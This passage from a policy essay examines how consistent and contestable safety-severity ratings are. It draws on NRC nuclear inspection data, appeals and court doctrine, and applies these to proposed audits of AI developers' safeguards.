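A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table also shows that the offices agreed on only 10 of the 20 findings that at least one of them rated above green, which might matter more to a company under inspection.

Real inspection findings are even more lopsided. In the first year of colour ratings, NRC staff initially rated 632 findings green and 26 above green, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Significance Determination Process* (2002). Two raters assigning colours at random in those proportions would agree 92% of the time. With such data, a few disagreements also lower kappa sharply. If two raters each rate 96 of 100 findings green and give the same rating to 96, their kappa is only 0.48. A regulator should therefore publish the whole table of ratings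 as well as the kappa. With four colours, it should use a weighted kappa that penalises a split between green and red more than one between green and white.

### Regional differences at the NRC

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not seem to have published a kappa (agreement between raters, corrected for chance) for its inspectors. The best evidence on whether they agree is a comparison of the NRC's four regions from 2000 to 2012 in *Nuclear Power* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report's low-level group combines green findings, the lowest rating in the NRC's Significance Determination Process, with the least serious violations that the NRC handles outside that process.

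| Region | Reactors | Low-level findings per reactor | Low-level findings per 1,000 inspection hours | Higher-level findings per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast | 33 | 57.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Northeast | 26 | 96.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Midwest | 24 | 131.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| West | 21 | 153.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

NRC officials offered several explanations for the low-level gap, and GAO checked those it had data on. Inspection hours didn't explain the gap, since the West had the fewest in total and still had 2.3 times as many findings per hour as the Southeast. (GAO puts the ratio above 3.5 because it also divided the hourly rate by the number of reactors, which was unnecessary.) Reactor age didn't explain it, since older reactors should have more problems and the Southeast's were older on average than the West's. Closer NRC scrutiny didn't explain it either, since the Southeast had more reactors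 under increased oversight in 36 of 48 quarters.

The one remaining explanation for the gap between regions was that companies running several plants can share what they learn. In the Southeast, 94% of reactors belonged to such fleets, compared with 24% in the West, but GAO could not tell how much of the gap this accounted for. Some NRC officials, including inspectors in the West, thought their region pursued low-level findings more aggressively and that managers interpreted the criteria differently. Regions could also combine several issues into one finding or split them up. GAO recorded that the NRC's own later analysis confirmed that regions differed in how they applied some of the guidance.

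None of these figures comes from two offices rating the same finding, so they can't show how often the offices would have disagreed. Similar findings can also deserve different colours. NRC officials told GAO that similar faults in the backup feedwater pumps at two plants were rated green at one and white at the other because they affected the plants' safety differently.

The higher-level findings varied less, apart from the Midwest, which had more than three times as many violations of one type as other regions. NRC officials attribute the smaller variation to the extra review these findings get from headquarters. That is plausible, though each region had fewer than 100 of them in 13 years. In the first year, inspectors used the paper worksheets to rate 11 reactor-safety findings above green. Analysts reviewed and recalculated all 11, and two became green. More than 130 resident inspectors,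 who work full-time at the plants, shared those 11 cases, so most had no practice with the worksheets.

### The 2026 reform

Most of the regional gap is at the bottom of the scale, where inspectors decide whether a deficiency is more than minor. In 2002 several inspectors told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the test's phrase "credible impact on safety" was too subjective. Until this year the test still asked whether an issue had the "potential to lead to a more significant safety concern", a phrase the agency never defined, according to the NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*.

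The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026) proposes replacing such phrases with things inspectors can observe, as part of moving the test into the SDP. A deficiency would generally be more than minor only if it had some actual impact, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not do its job. A loss of safety margin that left the equipment operable would be minor.

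The staff's evidence is mainly trends. The regional gap peaked in 2013. In 2015 the NRC gave inspectors new guidance and training, and the regions moved closer together. But the training happened only once, and the staff say its effect fades as inspectors leave.

The staff also compared self-revealing green findings, which come to light when equipment fails, for example, with those that inspectors have to identify, which depend more on how they interpret the test. Self-revealing findings fell by 25% to 50% over 20 years. Inspector-identified findings fell much more steeply from 2015 to 2020, then rebounded more strongly. One would expect this pattern if inspectors had changed how they interpreted the test, but the pandemic also disrupted inspections in 2020, and the NRC had revised its examples of minor issues the year before. The staff give no figure for how often two inspectors would disagree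 about the same issue.

The reform makes the test clearer but also raises the threshold, so the staff expect fewer green findings. That will make it harder to judge whether the reform worked. If the new test removed 80% of low-level findings in every region, the gap between the West and the Southeast would shrink from 97 findings per reactor to 19, even if inspectors disagreed as much as before and the West still issued 2.7 times as many findings as the Southeast.

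#### The commissioners' reservations

The Commission approved the new test on 25 March, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Two commissioners who voted for it had reservations about its side effects. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell agreed that earlier training and practice cases had brought only short-term success, but he pointed out that an unknown share of deficiencies would now appear only in the companies' own records. He asked for an evaluation by the end of 2027 and a later review of whether inspectors apply the test consistently. The later review would cover both published findings and issues that inspectors had dismissed as minor. A review of published findings alone would miss every case in which one inspector dismissed what another would have reported.

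Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, was more worried about the combination of changes, since the staff also wanted to end a regular team inspection of how well companies find and fix their own problems. He feared the changes together could "turn a proactive process into a reactive one", and asked for assessments in December 2028 and December 2029.

The Commission kept the team inspection but made it smaller and less frequent, as both commissioners had wanted. It overruled them on engineering inspections, which will happen every three years instead of every year. The staff had listed a yearly engineering inspection as one reason fewer green findings would not hide a plant's decline. The Commission ordered a broad assessment of all the changes but did not mention Crowell's check on consistency in its order.

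Aird's (2026) summary of the most recent self-assessment, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, has no figure for agreement between inspectors. Aird reports that 12 of 17 measures were green, two yellow and three red. The five that fell short concern such things as staffing, completed inspections and inspectors' experience at different plants, and Aird attributes most of the shortfall to a government shutdown.

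The reform has also made some ratings milder. In August the NRC (2026) changed its rules for findings about workers' radiation exposure. A "substantial potential for overexposure" used to be one threshold for a rating above green, but now it only makes an issue more than minor. Inspectors no longer have to agree whether the potential was substantial enough for a white rating, but a lapse that would have been white for that reason last year can now be green.

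### Software flaws and AI failures

Many people in computer security rate severity without a risk model, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a software flaw, such as whether the attacker needs a login, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take full control of a program scores 9.8 ("critical"). If the analyst decides that the attacker would need an ordinary user's login, the score falls to 8.8 ("high").

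Analysts often answer the same scoring questions differently. In 2023 Julia Wunder, Andreas Kurtz and three co-authors surveyed 196 users of CVSS, a system for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities, and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently for common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 users, 68% gave different severity ratings to vulnerabilities they had already rated. That figure doesn't show how far the ratings moved. Still, it suggests that a fixed formula does little for consistency if people have to interpret the questions used to calculate the score.

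Nobody appears to have published agreement figures for AI severity ratings or AI audits. In the closest work I know of, from 2025, Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues sorted failures in teams of cooperating AI agents into 14 types and reported a kappa of 0.88 after refining their definitions. Their raters had a full record of what each agent did, whereas an auditor rating the missing filter has no such record of where attackers went.

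### What agreement costs

A regulator can nearly always get raters to agree more by letting them consider less. Suppose that 10 out of 100 issues matter. Under a strict rule, all raters flag the same 6 of those 10 and nothing else, so their kappa is 1 but they all miss 4. Under a looser test, each rater flags 8 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 90. If their errors are independent, two raters agree on about 88 of the 100 issues and their kappa is about 0.46, but each misses only 2 issues that matter. The strict rule therefore treats companies more equally but catches fewer problems.

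The NRC's new test involves the same trade-off. Its staff thought a strict "actual impact" rule could hide the cause of a fault when a company quickly restores the equipment, and they added an exception. With agreement from headquarters, inspectors can still report an issue that is new, keeps recurring or seriously reduces a safety margin. This brings back some judgement, but only in a few cases.

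An "actual impact" test would work for the example finding, since the filter was off. But if another access route had the same faulty release procedure and its filter happened to stay on, raters using the test would call the finding minor, even though the next software update might switch the filter off.

Other ways of improving agreement have costs too:

| Method | Evidence from the NRC | Cost |
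|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Replaced inconsistent case-by-case ratings of unsecured security documents | Leaves out any fact without a branch, such as whether attackers found the gap |
| Worked precedents | Examples of minor issues did not end the disputes, partly because they used vague terms too | Raters may stretch an old case to fit a new one |
| Review panel | Higher-level findings, which get more review, varied less by region | One agreed colour hides how far the members differed |
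| Calibration exercises, in which raters compare answers to the same cases | Training in 2015 brought the regions closer together | The effect fades, and everyone may learn the same mistake |

A regulator can largely avoid the panel's drawback by keeping each member's private first answer, as in expert elicitation. It would then have a measure of agreement for every finding with almost no extra work.

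### A test for a regulator with few findings

An AI regulator could not learn much about whether its raters agree from real findings alone. Even the NRC, with about a hundred reactors, issued no yellow or red findings from 2017 to 2020, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC’s Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening*. If two AI auditors rated ten findings with the same mix of colours and the same 90% agreement as the two offices above, the 95% range for their kappa would run from below 0 to 1.

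If one Illinois developer gets milder ratings than another, the public won't know whether it has better safeguards or a more lenient auditor. GAO had the same difficulty telling whether differences came from the NRC's regions or from the plants they inspected.

The regulator could write its own test cases instead, by varying four facts in the example finding:

- **Duration:** the filter was off for 3, 30 or 300 days.
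- **Access:** the route was open to anyone or only to vetted customers.
- **Monitoring:** staff relied on the filter's alerts or did not.
- **Capability tier:** the model was past Anthropic's CB-1 or CB-2 threshold.

That makes 24 cases. The added-risk formula rates 4 of them green, 6 white, 7 yellow and 7 red, using the example's numbers and assuming that all attempts move to an open route but only 2% use a vetted one. Real findings would be spread much less evenly. If two raters agreed on 80% of the cases, their kappa would be about 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95.

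Raters from the regulator and the audit firms should rate the cases independently in two rounds. In the first, they would see only the kind of evidence an inspector collects, such as sign-up rules and logs. In the second, some weeks later, they would rate the same cases with every input stated. Disagreement in the second round would point to unclear instructions or arithmetic errors. Any additional disagreement in the first would probably come from how raters estimate the inputs, which clearer instructions alone won't fix.

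Pairs of cases that differ in only one fact would show where raters need a rule. If raters agreed on how duration affects a rating but disagreed on how vetting customers does, the regulator could define what counts as vetting and leave the rest to judgement. It should write new cases and repeat the test when new raters join, and at least once a year, because developers' safeguards will have changed.

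## How a rating can be disputed

Calibration tests can show how often raters disagree, but not whether a particular company's yellow rating is right. A US reactor operator gets one full chance to contest a finding's colour before the NRC settles it, and a much narrower chance afterwards.

### The NRC's route

After its panel of managers chooses a preliminary colour above green, the NRC sends the operator its analysis. The operator can respond at a public regulatory conference or in writing. *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station, Units 1 and 2* (2013), a preliminary letter from the NRC to a plant in New York, gave the company ten days to choose between these options and 30 days to respond. The NRC also told the company which inputs had influenced the result most.

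The public can watch a conference but can speak only after it closes, according to the transcript in *Supplement to the Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1 Dropped Stator Regulatory Conference* (Werner, 2014). After the operator's presentation, NRC staff leave the room to confer and return with questions. The panel later reviews what the operator said, and the NRC sends a final letter. The goal is to send that letter within 255 days of identifying the issue.

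The operator then has 30 days to appeal under Attachment 2 of Manual Chapter 0609, unless it skipped both the conference and the written reply. The NRC (2024) accepts an appeal only on one of these grounds:

- The staff departed from the SDP's guidance or did not justify the rating.
- The staff ignored actual equipment, procedures or plant configurations that the operator had pointed out before the final rating.
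- The operator has new information, and had told the NRC earlier that it was still developing it.

An operator can't appeal the staff's choice of modelling assumptions if the staff wrote down why they rejected its view.

The regional administrator, who typically signed the final letter, has 30 days to accept or refuse the appeal. An accepted appeal goes to a panel with at least two technical experts and an enforcement specialist. At least one member must be new to the case. The panel can recommend a higher colour as well as a lower one. The NRC aims to answer within 45 days, and its answer is final within the SDP. An appeal that took the full time at every step would add 105 days to the 255, almost a year in total.

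Formal appeals almost never succeed. In *Request for Changes to the Significance Determination Appeal Process*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, Uhle (2019) counted 12 appeals and found the NRC's decisions on ten. None of those ten changed a rating. The NRC reviewed the five that came before January 2008, when it narrowed the grounds for appeal, and refused to review the five that came after. Uhle objected that operators had to appeal to the official who made the original decision, and asked that they be able to appeal to the agency's executive director. In 2021 the NRC added a public meeting for accepted appeals, but it kept the same grounds and still sent appeals first to the original decision-maker.

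The count comes from an interested party and stops in 2019. It also leaves out disputes that operators won before the final letter, when the NRC is most willing to change its numbers.

### Browns Ferry's valve

On 23 October 2010, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama tried to start a cooling loop on unit 1, but a valve did not open. Its disc, the part that blocks the pipe, had come off the stem and stuck. In an accident, the loop would have pumped water into the core. Losing it mattered most in a fire, because the fire plan of the plant's operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), left few other ways to supply that water.

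At the conference in April 2011, TVA argued that it had committed no performance deficiency, because the manufacturer had made the valve's threads too small and TVA could not reasonably have known. It also argued that vibration from the pump would have shaken the disc loose in time. It asked the NRC to use Appendix M, the qualitative method, because the risk model left out other ways to cool the core. TVA assessed the finding as green.

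The NRC's *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding* (2011) partly accepted the first argument. The NRC had originally blamed the valve's design and maintenance. It now accepted that undersized welds were probably not a main cause and blamed TVA's testing instead. TVA staff had checked the valve by watching indicator lights and the stem, and neither shows whether the disc is attached.

The NRC rejected the vibration argument because TVA had relied on single tests that used air hammers to shake a model whose parts were not all to the same scale. Neither of the discs that stuck in 1974 and 2010 had come free. The NRC also refused to use Appendix M because its existing risk model gave a reasonable answer in time.

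But the NRC did run the model again, this time crediting operators with improvised actions that no procedure covered. The estimated risk fell by a factor of about eight. The NRC also added fires in the control building, which it had previously left out, and these contributed 5 × 10⁻⁵. The result was still above 10⁻⁴, so the finding stayed red.

TVA appealed on the last permitted day, arguing that its testing programme was adequate. The NRC refused the appeal two weeks later because it had already considered the point, but ordered an independent review. In its *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011), sent that August, the NRC conceded that its own staff and industry experts disagreed about what the testing code required. It then reworded the deficiency a second time, as a failure to have adequate programmes for motor-operated valves, but kept the rating at red.

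In May the NRC called TVA's 2008 test data on the valve ambiguous, because a sound valve had given similar readings. In August it cited the same data as evidence that the disc had come off, and faulted TVA for not noticing. The two positions are compatible, since an unclear reading can be a good reason to look closer, but the NRC did not explain this in its letter.

### Arkansas Nuclear One's dropped stator

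On 31 March 2013, a temporary crane collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One and dropped a 525-ton generator stator. Unit 1, which was shut down for refuelling, lost outside power for about six days. Water from a broken fire main damaged electrical equipment serving unit 2, which had been running at full power. The operator, Entergy, had not load-tested the crane. The NRC's preliminary ratings were red for unit 1 (3.8 × 10⁻⁴) and yellow for unit 2 (2.8 × 10⁻⁵). Entergy calculated 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ for unit 1 and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ for unit 2, which would make both ratings white.

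The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014) answers Entergy's claims one at a time. These are the main ones for unit 1:

| Disputed input | Entergy's position | NRC's first position | NRC's final position | Estimate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the core is uncovered | 115 hours | 96 hours | 115 hours | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ (red) |
| Restoring outside power in time | 97% likely | Would take 6 days | 90% likely | 6 × 10⁻⁵ (yellow) |
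| Powering a separate pump | Another way to cool the core | No credit | No extra credit | 6 × 10⁻⁵ (yellow) |

Workers had connected temporary power after 4.4 days, or about 106 hours. That would have been too late if the core had been uncovered at 96 hours, but in time if it had been uncovered at 115. So although the first concession by itself left the finding red, it greatly strengthened Entergy's second argument.

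The gap between 90% and 97% could not have made the finding white. Even if all the remaining risk had shrunk in proportion to the chance of failure, the estimate would have been 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is yellow. The pump mattered more, but the NRC gave it no extra credit because, as with the other recovery methods, workers would have had to run cables from an outside source through a hot, dark and flooded plant. If the pump had been an independent backup with a 90% chance of working, the estimate could have fallen to as low as 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is white.

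For unit 2, the NRC accepted that a backup diesel generator could have helped in slower accidents. Taking the generator into account, the risk estimate was 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, just above the threshold between white and yellow. Both units received a final rating of yellow.

### More inputs, more to contest

Entergy and the NRC began a factor of 80 apart on unit 1, and the final letter shows how much each concession moved the estimate. But the same detail favours an operator with many engineers and lawyers, because it will contest only the inputs that worsen its rating. In the missing-filter example, the added risk is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ if all attackers move to the open route. If the developer persuaded the auditor to lower any two of the uncertain inputs by a quarter each, the estimate would fall to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the rating would drop from yellow to white. Nobody at the conference would have a reason to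 point out errors in the developer's favour. The NRC found one at Browns Ferry when it added the control-building fires, but finding such errors takes staff that a small AI regulator may not have.

The NRC's limit on appeals is a sensible way to prevent endless argument about inputs. The operator can challenge each assumption once, and the staff must answer in writing. The operator can't reopen an assumption after the staff have answered it.

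Some inputs to a rating are set by policy. At Nine Mile Point, operators lost cooling to a shut-down core. The NRC put the chance that they would fail to restore it at 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the chance that they would then fail to add water at 4 × 10⁻⁵. The product is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. But the NRC tells analysts never to put the combined chance of several human errors below 10⁻⁶, and that limit put the finding at about the boundary between green and white. An AI regulator might set a similar minimum for the chance that several safeguards fail together. It would be better for all developers to debate such a rule when the regulator writes it than for each to dispute it after a finding.

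### What American courts would ask

Federal courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied that test to an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency had argued that the benefits were uncertain because drivers might detach the belts. The Court ruled against it, partly because the agency had never explained why it did not require airbags instead. An agency can act under uncertainty, but it must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

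*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided the same month, shows how much uncertainty a court will tolerate. The NRC had assumed that buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, which no one could test over thousands of years. The Court upheld the assumption because the NRC had openly considered the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere. It said judges should generally defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

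In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended its 40-year practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. A judge would now decide independently what a federal AI law meant by "catastrophic risk", or whether it let an agency rate findings at all. The ruling left deference on facts and policy in place, so a judge would be more lenient in reviewing an agency's estimate of how many attackers used an open route.

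These cases bind federal agencies, and no federal agency rates AI developers yet. New York's courts apply their own version of the arbitrary-and-capricious test to state agencies. The auditors in Illinois and under the White House accord are private, so a developer could not usually ask a court to review their ratings as government decisions. It would have to rely on its contract with the auditor, or wait until an official acted on the rating.

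### What European courts would ask

The European Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and they may not go further than their aim requires. Before fining a provider under the AI Act, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow a response. The EU's courts can then use their own judgement to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. They review complex technical assessments more lightly, mainly for factual errors and manifest mistakes.

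In *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Commission had blocked a merger based on a prediction of how the merged company would behave. The Court of Justice held that, even under that lighter review, judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support such a prediction. An assumption that attackers would find an unfiltered route is also a prediction about behaviour. But in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed before anyone had proved that it harmed people. Authorities could act early if the risk was more than hypothetical and they had assessed the science as thoroughly as they could.

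The AI Act also requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine. A scale like the borrowed INES table would therefore be a poor basis for a fine, because it gives the same level to a 30-day gap and a 300-day gap.

### Could a rating survive without a validated model?

A developer would have strong arguments against a rating. The colour bands come from reactor accidents, nobody has measured how often weapon-seekers try, and the same logs can support any rating from green to red. If the regulator chose yellow, the developer's lawyer would say that no rational connection existed between the facts and the colour. The developer could also argue that it could not have known in advance what would count as yellow. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against two broadcasters because the agency had not given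 fair notice of its stricter policy. Fox had not been fined, but the Court recognised that the finding could still damage its reputation.

The regulator's lawyer would reply that courts require reasons and evidence, and that neither *State Farm* nor *Pfizer* requires a validated model. The NRC itself rates unsecured documents with a decision tree and some reactor findings with seven qualitative attributes. An AI regulator that published its scale in advance, stated its assumptions and answered the developer's objections would have a reasonable case.

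The regulator's argument is stronger when the rating only decides where inspectors go next, because "probably above green" is a reasonable ground for a visit. Such a rating might not be reviewable, since American courts generally require a final decision with legal consequences, and EU courts require a binding effect. A developer can still lose customers over a published colour, so the regulator should offer a conference even when no court would require one.

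A penalty needs stronger evidence than a rating does. In competition cases, EU courts resolve doubt in the company's favour, and they might well do the same for AI fines. Under New York's RAISE Act, the state's attorney general has to sue for penalties, so a court would weigh the evidence itself. It would be safest to base a fine on what the records prove, which is that the release procedure had no check and the filter was off for 30 days on a route the developer had said it covered. The regulator could use a colour to decide which cases to pursue, but it shouldn't multiply a fine by ten because an estimate crossed from white to yellow.

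### A file that would stand up

In the 2002 edition of its appeal procedure, the NRC (2002) said that the written basis for a rating should let a knowledgeable reader reconstruct its logic. For the missing filter, such a file might contain:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Deficiency | The release procedure without a check, the developer's claim that the filter covered every route, and the lack of an alarm when the filter stopped receiving traffic |
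| Condition | Configuration records showing when the filter went off and came back on, and on which route |
| Method | The scale and its version, with the date the auditor chose it |
| Inputs | Each value and its range, where it came from, and who supplied it |
| Rival assumptions | Green (8 × 10⁻⁷) if attempts followed ordinary traffic, yellow (1.6 × 10⁻⁵) if they all moved |
| Objections | Each of the developer's arguments, the auditor's answer, and how far it moved the estimate |
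| Decision | The colour, the reason for it, and each panel member's first private answer |
| Withheld evidence | What the auditor kept back, from whom, and whether the colour depends on it |

The developer would probably make arguments similar to TVA's. It might say that a supplier's software update switched the filter off, that the model's refusals would have stopped attackers anyway, and that the auditor used the wrong method. The first entry should therefore give several independent grounds for the deficiency. The NRC had to replace its account of the Browns Ferry deficiency twice because each version relied heavily on a point that experts disputed.

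Before issuing the rating, the auditor could give the file to an analyst who had not worked on the case and ask for a colour. If the analyst chose a different one, the auditor would find the weak point before the developer's lawyers did. The auditor should also record the check. In 2016 the NRC's Inspector General reported that the agency had said independent audits of above-green findings took place but could not produce documents for those audits.

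### Ratings that look too low

Only the operator can appeal an NRC rating, although the appeal panel can raise the colour. Someone who lives near the plant can comment after the conference or petition the agency to take enforcement action, but American courts rarely review a decision not to enforce. If regulators hear appeals only from companies, corrections will mostly lower ratings.

Under the AI Act, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can file a complaint about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk, but neither right includes an appeal against a mild rating. A regulator could let anyone request a review of a published green or white rating within 30 days, on the grounds that the auditor misapplied the method or missed a specific fact. Rivals would be tempted to misuse this, so the regulator should be able to reject a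 request that gives neither reason. The developer's engineers would be the most useful people to hear from, since they may know that other routes had the same gap. They would need a way to submit evidence confidentially.

### Evidence that has to stay secret

Outsiders can't effectively dispute a rating if they can't see the evidence behind it. At Browns Ferry, the NRC published its reasons but withheld the addendum containing the detailed risk calculation, on the grounds that it was security-related. Readers learned that the risk had fallen about eightfold and was still above 10⁻⁴, but they could not check either claim. In a 2014 security case at Arkansas Nuclear One, the NRC described even the final rating only as "greater than green".

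In the missing-filter case, the auditor would have to withhold from the public customers' messages, any dangerous biology in them, and the tricks that get past the filter. The public could still see the dates, the share of traffic, and the number of requests that the repaired filter flagged. The developer already holds most of the withheld material, so it could contest the rating in full.

The reverse problem arises if an intelligence agency supplies the number of serious attempts. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a US appeals court ruled that a company forced to sell its wind farms on national-security grounds had a right to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. If an AI finding is yellow only because of the secret number, the regulator could have a cleared reviewer from outside the agency test the number, and publish the milder colour until the reviewer reports.
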